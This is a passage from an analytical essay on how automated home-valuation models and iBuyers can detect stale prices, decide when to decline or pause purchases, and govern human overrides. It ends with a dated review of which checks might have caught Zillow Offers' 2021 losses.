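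These results conflict with the profession's advice against simple averages. An appraiser who uses judgement to set the weights can give less weight to a poor comparable, but can also decide on a value first and then choose weights that produce it. Eriksen and colleagues argue that an equally weighted average of the adjusted comparables is the least biased estimate. But averaging doesn't correct for out-of-date prices. Before the time adjustments in the example above, the three comparables ranged from $390,000 to $404,000, so any weighting would have overvalued a home worth $384,000.

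### Missing adjustments and late values

Comparable sales are typically six months old at the time of the appraisal, according to the FHFA, the federal agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When prices rise 18% a year, as they did at the peak in 2021, an unadjusted sale price of that age leaves out a rise of roughly 9%.

In *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, Doerner and Susin (2024) studied almost a million appraisals for home purchases from 2015 to 2023. Appraisers made a time adjustment to at least one comparable in 17% of them. According to Zillow's local price indexes, 89% needed an adjustment of more than 2%. Index errors for individual homes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. When appraisers adjusted, the amounts were often too small. In the middle of the distribution, their adjustments averaged about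 4.5%, compared with 9% according to the indexes.

Appraisers also seem to have adjusted for time mainly when it helped the sale. Assuming the time adjustment came last, 20% of appraisals would have been below the contract price without one. Appraisers adjusted for time in 65% of those cases, but in only 5% of the others.

In the 5% of cases with the lowest predicted adjustments, the indexes implied an average reduction of 3.5%, but the adjustments appraisers made averaged zero. This result is the most relevant to a market downturn. It suggests that appraisers would have been slow to recognize one, though the evidence is limited because most of the data come from a rising market.

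Appraisals lagged behind prices during the boom. The share of appraisals below the contract price was usually 7% to 9%, but it reached as high as 22% in 2021 and 2022. It also rose every summer, when prices grow fastest. Doerner and Susin find the seasonal pattern hard to justify, because appraisers could have predicted it.

Some delay can be sensible. Doerner and Susin cite a 1991 study by Quan and Quigley, who argued that it is reasonable for appraisers to give only part of the weight to new evidence when individual sale prices are noisy. In a simple version of this idea,

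new value = k × value from recent sales + (1 − k) × previous value

Suppose k is 0.5 and a home's true value falls from $400,000 to $376,000. Even if recent sales match the new value exactly, the next three valuations are $388,000, $382,000 and $379,000. A low k reduces errors from unusual sales in a stable market, but it makes valuations adjust more slowly after a regime change. An AVM that averages its latest estimate with earlier ones has the same problem.

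### Applying reconciliation to models

An AVM company can keep separate estimates that rely on different evidence. One might use completed sales, another newly signed contracts, and a third rents. The company should record the date of the newest price used in each estimate. It can then track how far apart the estimates are without waiting for its own homes to resell.

Suppose a model based on old sales is 4% too high after a fall in prices, with a spread of 5% around that. An estimate from new contracts is right on average but has a spread of 10% because there are few contracts. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a spread of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2%. A gap of 4% on one home therefore means little. Across 100 homes, the spread of the average gap is only 1.1%, so an average gap of 4% is a strong warning.

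| Estimate | Typical error on one home | Typical error of the average for 100 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Old-sales model | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| New-contract estimate | 10% | 1.0% |
| Old-sales model minus the average gap | 5.1% | 1.0% |

The old-sales model is better for a single home, even after the fall. For the average of 100 homes, the noisier but newer estimate is much better. Subtracting the average gap from the old-sales model's estimates keeps their detail about each home and takes the general price level from the new contracts. This works only if the new-contract estimate has no general bias. The gap shows only that the two estimates disagree, so the company should investigate which one is wrong before it makes the correction.

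Agreement is much weaker evidence if the estimates use the same data. Suppose three models each have a typical error of 5%.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Typical gap between two models | Typical error of the three-model average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 3.2% | 4.7% |

Models with correlated errors agree more closely than independent models do, but their average is less accurate. Three vendors may use different algorithms but train them on the same public records. If prices fall 6% and none of the new sales has reached those records, all three estimates can be about 6% too high and still agree. Before counting an estimate as independent, the company should check where the model's price data comes from and whether its past errors coincided with the other models' errors.

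People may also change the inputs to remove a disagreement. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* reports that some appraisers described the same comparable home less favourably when the contract price was above an AVM's estimate. This justifies a larger upward adjustment for the home they are valuing. Among borrowers with large loans relative to their homes' value, those whose appraisals contained inconsistent descriptions were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on payments.

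An iBuyer can make this harder by having at least one person or model value each home without access to the seller's asking price or the company's purchase target. The first appraisers in the foreclosure study similarly worked without a contract price. The company should also choose the weights for its estimates in advance and record a reason for any later change. The Appraisal Foundation's *USPAP Standards 1-4* (2021) similarly require appraisers to keep the data and analysis that support their opinions.

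For each home, the record should include the separate estimates, the age of the evidence behind them, the assumed price growth and the name of anyone who changed the final value. If Zillow's managers overrode its analysts' prices, as investors alleged, a record like this would show by how much. Once the homes resell, a company can compare the original and changed values with the actual prices. It may find that changes made because of a cracked foundation improved its estimates, while changes made to win more purchases only led it to pay more for homes.

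## Deciding when to decline or stop buying

An alarm or a wide prediction interval helps an iBuyer only if it changes what the company buys. Refusing to bid on an unusual home protects the company from a bad valuation of that home, but it gives almost no protection when prices have fallen everywhere. The company then has to buy fewer homes, pay less for all of them or stop buying.

### Chow's rule

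C. K. Chow proposed a rule for declining to answer in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and analyzed the trade-off between errors and refusals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong answer costs $1 and a refusal costs 20 cents, the machine should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong is at least 20%. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form that works for any measure of loss:

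decline if expected loss from acting ≥ cost of declining

Suppose an iBuyer expects to make $8,000 on a $400,000 home before allowing for adverse selection, and turning the seller away costs it $1,000 in lost referrals. In the earlier example, adverse selection cost about $5,800 per home when the model's errors had a spread of 5%. The company would still expect to make about $2,200, so it should buy. When the spread was 7%, adverse selection cost about $11,400. The company would then expect to lose about $3,400 by buying, more than the $1,000 it would lose by declining, so it should decline.

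A company may instead decide in advance what share of homes to refuse. According to *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020), it is then best to refuse the cases whose outcomes vary most around the prediction. For an AVM, these should be the homes with the highest FSDs.

Both versions of the rule need an accurate estimate of the risk. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. An AVM that has missed a 6% fall in prices has this problem. If it reports an FSD of 5%, its typical error is now 7.8%, as in the first worked example, but the rule still uses 5%. A company that refuses homes with a typical error above 7% would therefore keep buying homes it should refuse under its own limit.

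### A curve for ten homes

Selective prediction means acting only on the predictions that seem most reliable. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for refusing a case. The first is that similar cases have had very different outcomes, as on a street where matching houses sell for widely varying prices. The second is that the case is unlike anything in the training data, as a converted church might be. A model has neither reason to refuse an ordinary three-bedroom house in a market that has just fallen.

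The table lists ten homes in order of FSD. The last column shows what their residuals would have been if prices had fallen by 6% of the predicted price.

| Home | FSD | Residual, stable market | Residual after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | −2% | −8% |
| 2 | 4% | +4% | −2% |
| 3 | 5% | −1% | −7% |
| 4 | 6% | −6% | −12% |
| 5 | 7% | +3% | −3% |
| 6 | 8% | −5% | −11% |
| 7 | 9% | +9% | +3% |
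| 8 | 10% | −4% | −10% |
| 9 | 12% | +14% | +8% |
| 10 | 15% | −12% | −18% |

A risk-coverage curve shows how the average error changes as the company accepts more cases, starting with the most reliable. Here "coverage" means the share of cases accepted, not the share of prices inside their intervals. The third column below gives the lowest error the company could have achieved if it had known the residuals in advance.

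| Homes bought, lowest FSD first | Average absolute error, stable market | Best possible | Average absolute error after the fall | Average residual after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | −5.0% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 2.5% | 7.3% | −7.3% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 3.2% | 7.2% | −7.2% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 7.0% | −6.3% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 8.2% | −6.0% |

In the stable market, declining to buy the two homes with the highest FSDs cuts the average error from 6.0% to 4.3%. After the fall, declining the same two homes still reduces the average absolute error, but the remaining homes sell for an average of 6.3% less than predicted, compared with 6.0% for all the homes. Even the two homes with the lowest FSDs sell for 5% less than predicted.

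The company can also refer a doubtful home to a person. Researchers call this learning to defer, and the model should defer when the person's expected loss, plus the cost of the person's time, is lower than the loss from either buying or declining. If an analyst charges $600 to inspect the home with an expected loss of $3,400, and can then price it well enough to break even, deferring costs $600, compared with an expected $3,400 for buying at the model's price and $1,000 for declining. But an analyst who relies on the same spring sales as the model will probably miss the same fall in prices, as many appraisers seem to do.

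### How refusal works when conditions change

A model's confidence can be least useful for finding errors when errors are most common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, adding simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. On clear pictures, refusing the least confident 10% of answers made the rest more accurate. This benefit shrank to nothing as the pictures got worse. Under the heaviest cloud, the models were right only about 15% of the time and still overconfident.

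Adjusting the confidence scores on clear pictures beforehand did not help. For the models trained on images of the Earth, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderately heavy cloud was 0.400 before the adjustment and 0.403 after. Another method roughly halved the gap in heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

Such adjustments do little for refusals because, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, rescaling all the scores in the same way leaves their order unchanged. If an iBuyer multiplies every FSD by 1.5 after a bad month and keeps refusing the tenth of homes with the highest FSDs, it will refuse the same homes as before. To do better, it needs a score that ranks the homes differently. Combining several models improved the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, but changes in the data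 still moved the results further from the best possible curve.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) separates uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty due to changed conditions. In one experiment with 100,000 film ratings, the system treated a prediction as more reliable if it had more past ratings of the film or by the viewer, much as an AVM might treat its estimate as more reliable where many homes have sold. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on the predictions that remained after the less reliable ones were dropped.

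| Share refused | New viewers, by number of ratings | Later ratings, by number of ratings | Later ratings, by disagreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new viewers, the error fell steadily as the system refused more cases. When the system learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, the error was slightly higher after refusing a quarter of the cases than after refusing none. An automated valuation model (AVM) could have the same problem in a neighbourhood with 200 sales from last year.

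Disagreement among models worked better for the film ratings, although all the differences over time were small. But after a sudden fall in home prices, models trained on the same sales from before the fall would still agree.

In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) studied when a model should decline to forecast, which is closer to an iBuyer's problem. They warn that a forecaster can give narrow intervals during periods it systematically gets wrong, so they trained a second model to predict large errors from patterns in the recent data. The second model ranked errors well on series from the same collection it was trained on, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between predicted and actual error ranks. It did worse on a different collection, but improved substantially after further training on 30% of that collection's forecast dates.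 An iBuyer would have to wait for homes to resell to get equivalent data.

### The error that all homes share

Even a perfect ranking of individual homes would leave the market risk in place, because only the errors particular to each home cancel across many purchases. If those errors are independent of each other and of the shared error, the average error on n homes has a spread of

√(shared spread² + individual spread² / n)

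If valuation errors have a spread of 5% from causes specific to each home and 3% from causes shared by all homes, the total spread is 5.8% for one home, 3.04% for the average of 100 homes and 3.00% for the average of 9,680, about the number Zillow bought in the third quarter of 2021. At $400,000 each, those homes would cost about $3.9 billion, and a 3% error would total $116 million.

Suppose the company declines to buy the half of the homes that are hardest to value, and this reduces the spread for individual homes from 5% to 3%. The spread for the remaining 4,840 homes taken together is still 3.00%.

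If a company expects to break even exactly and its errors follow a bell curve, the chance that its average return will be outside Zillow's guardrail, a range of ±2%, is

2 × (1 − Φ(2/3)) ≈ 0.5

| Shared spread | Chance of an average return outside ±2%, for 9,680 homes |
|---|---|
| 0% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 32% |
| 3% | 51% |
| 4% | 62% |

To miss the range only 5% of the time, the company needs a shared spread of about 1% (2%/1.96). It would have to forecast the whole market's movement that accurately several months ahead.

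Buying in many cities helps to the extent that their markets move separately. If half of the shared variance is national and the other half is independent in each of 20 equally large cities, the spread falls from 3% to about 2.2%. The company would still miss its range about 36% of the time, and adding more cities would not remove the national part of the variance.

### Buying less, paying less or selling sooner

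A company can respond to shared error by lowering every offer. With a shared spread of 3%, it would need an extra margin of about 2.9% to keep the chance of losing more than 2% at 5%. Under the assumptions of the earlier acceptance example, the share of owners who accept would then fall from 10% to about 4.5%. Lower offers would also make returns above the range more likely, so they protect the company from losses without improving the forecast.

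A cap on purchases limits the loss in dollars. If the company can afford to lose $60 million and wants to survive a market 6% below its forecast, it can hold

$60 million / (6% × $400,000) = 2,500 homes

The cap should include homes the company has agreed to buy, since it can't easily withdraw from those contracts. It should also apply to the combined total for cities whose prices tend to fall together.

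Selling homes sooner gives the market less time to move. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. If the company assumed the wrong growth rate, the error is proportional to the holding period, so cutting it from six months to two reduces a 3% error to 1%. If the market moves up and down at random, the error grows with the square root of time, and the same cut reduces it only to 1.7%. In that case, the company would have to resell within about 20 days to reach 1%.

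A pause stops the company from taking on more risk, but it still has to sell the homes it owns and complete its signed contracts. If it signs 100 contracts a week and each takes six weeks to close, it will buy about 600 more homes after the pause begins. The company therefore has to pause before it reaches its maximum acceptable loss.

### A stopping rule agreed in advance

Chow's rule also applies to a whole market. Suppose the iBuyer buys 100 homes a week and makes $8,000 on each in normal conditions. If the market has fallen 6% below forecast, the company loses $16,000 on each. It is considering a four-week pause, which would cost $1 million for idle staff and restarting.

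| | Market normal | Market has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Keep buying for four weeks | $3.2 million profit | $6.4 million loss |
| Pause for four weeks | $1 million loss | $1 million loss |

Pausing purchases costs the company $4.2 million if the market has not fallen and saves it $5.4 million if it has. The company should therefore pause when the chance that the market has fallen is at least 4.2/(4.2 + 5.4), or about 44%.

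Whether an alarm reaches that level depends on how often the market turns. Suppose it turns once every five years. The CUSUM chart in the earlier example gave a false alarm about every 465 weeks, so roughly 64% of its alarms would be real, and the company should pause when one sounds. With a shared weekly shock of 0.5% and the original settings, the chart gave a false alarm every 47 weeks, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. A pause would then cost too much on average, but the company could reduce its cap while it looked for other evidence.

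The company should settle these numbers while business is good. Zillow's pause in March 2020 followed an obvious event, but a gradual change has no clear date on which to act. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), written for banks, warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. It said banks should act when a model's results were consistently outside "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", and listed restricting the model's use as one possible response.

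A simple stopping rule for an iBuyer might look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Who can order it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More owners accept for two weeks, with offers at the same percentage of the model's value | Halve the city's purchase cap | Any senior pricing analyst | Four normal weeks, or evidence of a harmless cause |
| A CUSUM alarm, supported by more price cuts or slower sales | Stop new offers in the city | Head of risk, without the purchasing team's consent | 200 sales agreed since the alarm, with an average residual within 1% of zero |
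| Alarms in a quarter of the cities within a month | Stop new offers everywhere | Head of risk, whom only the board can overrule | Each city restarts separately, at half its old cap |

The exact figures would depend on the company's costs and its records of past alarms. If the residuals from 200 independent sales have a standard deviation of 5%, their average has a standard error of about 0.35%, but shocks that affect many sales at once could make it considerably larger.

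During a pause, the company has to keep valuing homes that other people sell, or it will have no evidence for deciding when to restart. Its own resales are poor evidence because for months most of them will be homes it bought before the alarm.

The person responsible for stopping purchases also needs the authority to do it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the earlier letter in April 2026, describes "effective challenge" as criticism from experts who are independent of the model and have enough standing in the organization to change it. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same assumptions or data. The guidance is not binding and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but an iBuyer that uses one growth forecast in every city faces the same kind of combined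 risk.

### When people should override the model

A complete ban on overrides would be a mistake, because a company can know its model is wrong before it can fix it. Suppose new contracts show that prices have risen 4%, but the model's training data end before the rise. Unadjusted offers will be too low, and most owners of good homes will refuse them. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance lists overlays as a possible remedy for a model that no longer performs as expected. In the investors' account of Zillow's overlays, managers likewise believed that the model was underpricing homes.

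Research on company sales forecasts shows when such changes tend to help. Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* found that staff at four large companies adjusted computer forecasts too often. According to an extract in Overcoming Bias' *Judgment Can Add Accuracy*, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points at all the companies except a retailer. The retailer's upward adjustments raised the error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction.

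*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments to the computer's forecasts typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when large. The researchers found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the computer lacked.

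These were forecasts of product sales, so the percentages may not apply to home prices. But adverse selection gives an iBuyer another reason to be careful with upward changes. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a guide for forecasters, recommends making changes only when the model is missing important information, and documenting the reasons. By that standard, an iBuyer could adjust for a cracked foundation or a run of new contracts, but not just to buy more homes, since wanting more homes isn't evidence of what they will resell for.

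An overlay that corrects for a lagging model should match a measured error and have an expiry date. If the company adds 4% to its offers and then retrains the model on newer sales, the model's estimates will rise by about 4%. Unless someone removes the overlay, the company will count the same price rise twice and overpay by about $16,000 on a $400,000 home.

The company should log every override, as it does when it reconciles estimates, and run its alarms on both the model's values and the final ones. If managers add 4% to three quarters of an accurate model's valuations, the values the company acts on will be 3% too high on average. An alarm that uses only the model's values would not detect this, because the model's average residual would still be zero.

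Staff with a target for the number of homes bought should not set the thresholds for stopping. In the example above, the company should pause when the chance of a fall reaches 44%. A manager who treats each purchase as worth an extra $4,000 because it counts towards a target would think a four-week pause cost $1.6 million more, whether or not the market had fallen. That manager would wait until the chance reached 60%.

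## Would these methods have caught the Zillow failure?

Several of these methods probably would have caught the failure. The first warning became public on 10 February 2021, almost nine months before Zillow announced it would close Zillow Offers. But the warning was unexpectedly high profits, and Zillow responded by raising its offers. The checks that could have shown Zillow was overpaying either needed records that only the company had, or would have given results after it had bought most of the homes.

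Some of the dates below come from Zillow's published results. Others come from former employees' accounts in the investors' complaint, which no court has tested, or from assumptions about what Zillow's records would have shown.

### Profits outside the guardrail

Zillow's average return was above its guardrail of ±200 basis points for three quarters in a row, reported in February, May and August 2021. In its letters for the first two quarters, Zillow attributed the better-than-expected results mainly to price rises it had not forecast.

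Part of each return came from lower renovation, holding and selling costs. The next table subtracts the savings Zillow reported at the time, in its February letter and in later remarks quoted in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*.

| Results reported | Return (basis points) | Reported cost savings | Return without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | +668 | 250, compared with the previous quarter | +418 |
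| 4 May | +549 | 280, compared with a year earlier | +269 |
| 5 August | +576 | 353, compared with a year earlier | +223 |

The adjustment is rough because the savings have different starting points, but all three returns remain above the guardrail. The forecasts therefore differed from the market by more than Zillow had allowed for.

The three adjusted returns average about +300 basis points and vary by only about 100 around that average. A manager could conclude that the forecasts were about 3% too low, add 3% to every offer and expect returns close to zero, with a 95% interval of roughly ±200 basis points. Or the manager could conclude that the forecasts can miss by several percent in either direction. In that case the spread should be measured around zero, which makes it about 315 basis points and the 95% interval roughly ±620.

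Zillow's actual return in the fourth quarter was −619, at the edge of the wider interval. The close match is partly luck, because three consecutive quarters in the same boom are too few to measure a spread reliably.

Zillow had some reason to raise its offers. It was buying fewer homes than planned, and a former data scientist said the company had concluded that it was underestimating price growth. But on 4 May, chief financial officer Allen Parker described the strong market behind the high returns as "temporal in nature". If the company expected the boom to end, it needed an end date for the higher offers. A wider interval would not have required it to guess when the boom would end.

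A wider interval would have reduced the losses only if it had also limited purchases. In the earlier example, a company that could afford to lose $60 million if prices came in 6% below forecast could hold 2,500 homes. Zillow owned about 3,140 at the end of June, so that cap would have restricted its purchases during the second quarter.

By the end of September Zillow owned 9,790 homes, and it bought about 8,600 more in the fourth quarter, mainly under contracts it had already signed. At $400,000 each, a 6% error on all 18,400 or so homes would cost about $440 million. Zillow's actual write-downs were $397 million.

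The $60 million limit is an assumption, and Zillow might have chosen a much higher one. Any strict cap would also have conflicted with its goal of buying 5,000 homes a month.

### Offers above the recommended price

A company that stores both its recommended price and its final offer can compare them the same day. In the complaint, a former pricing analyst says that Zillow began adding to his prices around March 2021. At first it added about $10,000 to roughly one offer in ten, an average of about $1,000 across all offers. By September, he said, the additions affected 90% of offers.

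The former data scientist described a larger, nationwide overlay that began around the end of May, averaged about 4%, and rose to 7% or 8% by July. If he was right, an alarm set to sound when final offers averaged 1% above recommended prices would have sounded by early June, before Zillow bought any of the third quarter's 9,680 homes.

Such an alarm shows that someone has raised the offers, but not that the higher offers are wrong. In the second quarter, buying homes cost Zillow 87.1% of their resale price. Paying 7% to 8% more would have reduced its return from +576 basis points to between −34 and −121, which is inside the guardrail. A manager who looked only at past returns could therefore have approved the alleged overlays, which were about the right size to remove the excess profit if prices kept beating the forecast as they had in the spring.

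The pricing analyst believed that the additions reflected the prices Zillow's machine learning team expected in 60 to 90 days, but gave no specific basis for this. If the analyst was right, the additions were part of the forecast, and the company should have tested them against resale prices.

The same analyst said that Zillow did ask him to review homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and that he always found they would have sold at his own price. His finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations. The reviews also left out homes that had sold despite an addition to his price, and a fair comparison would include every home.

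### Acceptance rates and resales

Zillow apparently had the data to notice quickly if more owners were accepting its offers. The former data scientist said his team updated a dashboard daily with the numbers of offers made, offers accepted and homes bought. Under the assumptions in the earlier acceptance example, a 4% overlay would raise the acceptance rate from 10% to about 24%. With hundreds of offers a week, the increase would be obvious within a week or two, so the alarm could have come in June.

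The public learned of the change on 5 August, when Zillow told shareholders about "rapid gains" in the share of offer requests that led to signed agreements. Managers used the dashboard to track purchase targets, so they had reason to welcome the increase.

Resale residuals would have come much later. Suppose Zillow made an offer on 1 June, closed the purchase 30 days later and resold the home after 74 days, the average holding period for homes it sold in the third quarter. It would have learned the resale price on 13 September. If Zillow bought homes at an even pace during the quarter, it had bought roughly 7,900 of the quarter's 9,680 homes by then.

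Zillow was selling about 230 homes a week, so a large error could have set off a CUSUM alarm by late September, only about three weeks before the company stopped signing contracts. The alarm could also have come later, because the 74-day average leaves out homes that were still waiting for renovation or a buyer.

The quarterly average was misleading in the third quarter. It fell almost back inside the guardrail, so the start of the losses looked like the drop in returns that Zillow had wanted.

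### A rough back-test for Phoenix

Phoenix was one of the cities where Zillow later struggled to recover what it had paid for homes. A full back-test would take a monthly price index, use only the values published by a given date, extend the trend for six months and compare the forecast with the actual values. Publication dates matter because the Case-Shiller index, which tracks repeat sales of the same homes, appears about two months late, so at the end of April 2021 a forecaster had index values only up to February.

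A study quoted on the property investors' forum BiggerPockets put the average Phoenix home at $356,078 at the end of April 2021 and $466,170 a year later, a rise of 30.9%. At a steady rate, that is about 2.3% a month, or 14.4% over six months, though annual figures make this only a rough estimate.

Growth may instead have been fastest in early summer. The last column uses growth of 3.5% a month from May to July and about 1.9% a month afterwards, which gives the same rise over the year.

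| Growth assumed on 30 April | Residual in October, even growth | Residual in October, faster early growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | +7.8% | +10.4% |
| 2% a month | +1.6% | +4.1% |
| 3% a month | −4.2% | −1.9% |

A forecast of 1% a month is close to the national growth rate over the year to May 2021, but it would have been far too low for Phoenix. Only a forecast well above 2% a month would have led a company to overpay, so a six-month extrapolation made in spring probably would not have predicted losses.

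The danger came from updating the forecast to follow recent growth. In the second pattern, a forecaster who extended the previous three months' growth at the end of July would have expected prices to rise 23% by the end of January. They would actually have risen about 12%, and homes would have sold for 9.1% less than forecast. The forecasts would have been too low in spring and too high in summer, even though prices never fell.

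Annual growth rates would have hidden the slowdown. Phoenix prices were up 33% on the year in the latest Case-Shiller report at the start of January 2022, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Housing experts are concerned about affordability* (2022). Zillow's *Shift Toward Seasonal Norms Could Benefit Buyers, Renters* (2021) reported that national annual growth reached a record 19.2% in a month when monthly growth continued to ease. A company forecasting the next six months should have watched the monthly figure.

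### What outside analysts saw

Outsiders could compare Zillow's asking prices with the purchase prices in public records. On 4 October, the investment bank RBC Capital Markets published an analysis of 32 Zillow homes for sale around Phoenix. According to the complaint, RBC concluded from the price cuts that Zillow had probably overpaid for many homes, and expected this to affect Zillow's results.

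Another firm, BTIG, disagreed the same day. It used two datasets of its own and expected Zillow's home-selling revenue to be at or above the top of the company's forecast. Revenue was far below it, so RBC was right, but an investor on 4 October had to choose between two conflicting analyses.

When Zillow paused purchases two weeks later, RBC called the news "noise, if not a positive long-term sign". BTIG now said its own data on Zillow's returns was "not encouraging". The share price soon recovered, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Zillow’s zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble*.

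Property technology analyst Mike DelPrete (2021) reported in *iBuying is Hard* that as the Phoenix housing market cooled between August and September, Zillow bought more homes and paid more for them, while the rival iBuyers Opendoor and Offerpad bought fewer and paid less. In September, Zillow's median purchase price was $65,000 above the market median, although this could partly reflect larger or newer homes.

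*Priced to Sell* (DelPrete, 2021) found on 24 October that Zillow's 250 Phoenix listings had a median asking price 6.2% below what Zillow had paid. Zillow had cut the price of 182 of them, by an average of $41,000. A few months earlier, iBuyers had typically resold Phoenix homes for about 10% more than they paid.

Unsold listings probably include too many of the worst purchases, since the better ones sell first. Even so, Phoenix prices rose over the year, so a falling market probably doesn't explain a typical loss of 6%. Zillow had paid more than the homes were worth, but asking prices can't show whether the cause was overlays, forecasts of continued rapid growth, adverse selection or some combination.

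KeyBanc Capital Markets extended the comparison to other cities in an analysis that the press reported on 1 November, the day before Zillow announced the closure. KeyBanc found that 66% of Zillow's homes were listed for less than Zillow had paid, with an average discount of 4.5%. The share was 93.4% in Phoenix and 94.3% in San Diego.

Zillow had the same information earlier, because it knew every asking price and price cut immediately. It could probably have made this comparison in September.

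### The checks in date order

The last column shows what each date rests on.

| Method | Data needed | Earliest alarm in 2021 | Direction | Action implied | Likely false alarms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided guardrail | Average return per home | 10 February | Forecasts too low | Wider interval, purchase cap | Cost savings, different mix of homes sold | Public figures |
| Later sale prices of refused homes | Refused offers, later sales | None: average gap under 1% in February | – | – | Few sales, homes that never sell | Public statement by Zillow |
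| Tests of home descriptions | Old and new descriptions | None for slower price growth | – | – | Expansion into new cities | Assumption |
| Final offer against recommended price | Both prices for every offer | March for single offers, early June for the average | Offers raised | Written reason and expiry date | Corrections to a model that lags | Allegations |
| Acceptance rate | Daily offers and acceptances | June inside Zillow, 5 August in public | Offers high for the market | Smaller cap during an investigation | Better service, advertising, fewer rivals | June: allegations and assumption. August: public statement |
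| Asking price against purchase price | Listings and purchase records | September inside Zillow, 4 October in public | Purchase prices too high | No new offers in that city | Small samples, cuts to sell quickly | September: assumption. October: public figures |
| Resale residuals | Saved forecasts and resale prices | Late September | Forecasts too high | No new offers | Shocks that many homes share | Assumption |

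The error changed direction between February and September, so an automatic correction based on the first alarm would have made the later error worse. A purchase cap would have limited the damage from an error in either direction.

### The comparison with Opendoor

Opendoor faced the same market in 2021 and kept buying. *Zillow Exits iBuying* (DelPrete, 2021) reports that Opendoor and Offerpad began paying less for homes in July as the market cooled, while Zillow continued to pay high prices. DelPrete concluded that the failure was specific to Zillow. His chart has no price scale, so it shows when the companies diverged but not by how much.

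This suggests that a company could react in time with the information available that summer. It doesn't show whether Opendoor used any of these checks. Opendoor may also have been quicker to lower its prices because it was ahead of Zillow and didn't need to catch up.

DelPrete doubted that Opendoor's success would last. The company had done well while prices rose quickly, and he asked whether its losses would grow with its size once price growth slowed. Opendoor faced a harder test in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Fortune (2022) reported that by October the number of homes for sale was up 33% from a year earlier nationally and 173% in Phoenix.

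Parcl Labs' *Phoenix, We Have a Problem* estimated that Phoenix prices had dropped 10% from their summer 2022 peak. iBuyers still held about $1 billion of homes there and were cutting asking prices by an average of more than 2% every two weeks. Selling all the homes at prices at the time would have lost them roughly $100 million, or 10% of the homes' value. Parcl Labs sells housing data, and its figures cover all iBuyers, not just Opendoor.

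In November 2022, DelPrete (2022) compared Opendoor's position with that of Zillow Offers a year earlier. He wrote that Zillow could close its iBuying business and keep its profitable core, while Opendoor had to continue.

In 2021, price growth slowed, and a company that lowered its offers promptly could avoid most of the damage. In 2022, prices fell while iBuyers already owned the homes, so improving their offers could protect them only on later purchases. Their losses on the homes they already held depended on how many they had bought and how quickly they could sell them.

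### Hindsight

The right warning is easy to pick once the outcome is known. In the spring of 2021, every published result suggested that Zillow was paying too little. Even after announcing the closure, Zillow raised its forecast for national home price growth over the next 12 months from 11.7% to 13.6% (Fortune, 2021). Seeing the problem did not require predicting a crash, but nobody could have told from the February results when the slowdown would come.

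The guardrail is the check least open to this objection because Zillow set the limits itself and announced them before the breach, whereas the 1% alarm for overlays and the $60 million loss limit were chosen afterwards.

Stopping all purchases on 10 February would also have cost Zillow at most about $83 million, its total return before interest and overheads on the homes it sold in the first half of the year. That is about a fifth of the later write-downs, but nobody knew in February how large those would be. Capping purchases instead would have kept part of that return.

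DelPrete warned in September 2021, before the failure, that iBuyers' recent profits came from record price growth and might shrink as the market slowed. National Mortgage News' *Zillow's house flipping hits snag as market shows signs it's cooling* quotes his warning. But he gave no date or amount, so a company couldn't have used his warning to decide how many homes to buy the following week.

### Alarms that managers ignored

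A more serious objection is that Zillow may already have had warnings. In the complaint, former employees say that the overlays were common knowledge and that pricing staff complained about them in an internal chat channel. The machine learning team reportedly insisted that the system was working correctly. When the data scientist asked his superior about the risk of overpaying, he learned that the company had "an increased appetite for risk".

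If these accounts are true, another alarm sent to the same people would probably have changed little. The stopping rule described earlier addresses this by giving someone outside the purchasing team the power to stop offers. If Zillow's account is right and the main problem was forecasting, the guardrail and resale residuals would have mattered more than a record of overlays. A company that doesn't know which problem it will have needs both kinds of check.

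Accepting more risk to gain market share can also be a legitimate decision. Before the closure, RBC analyst Brad Erickson told Asset Securitization Report that Zillow probably didn't care much about losing money at that stage. Whoever approves such a decision should know how much the company could lose.

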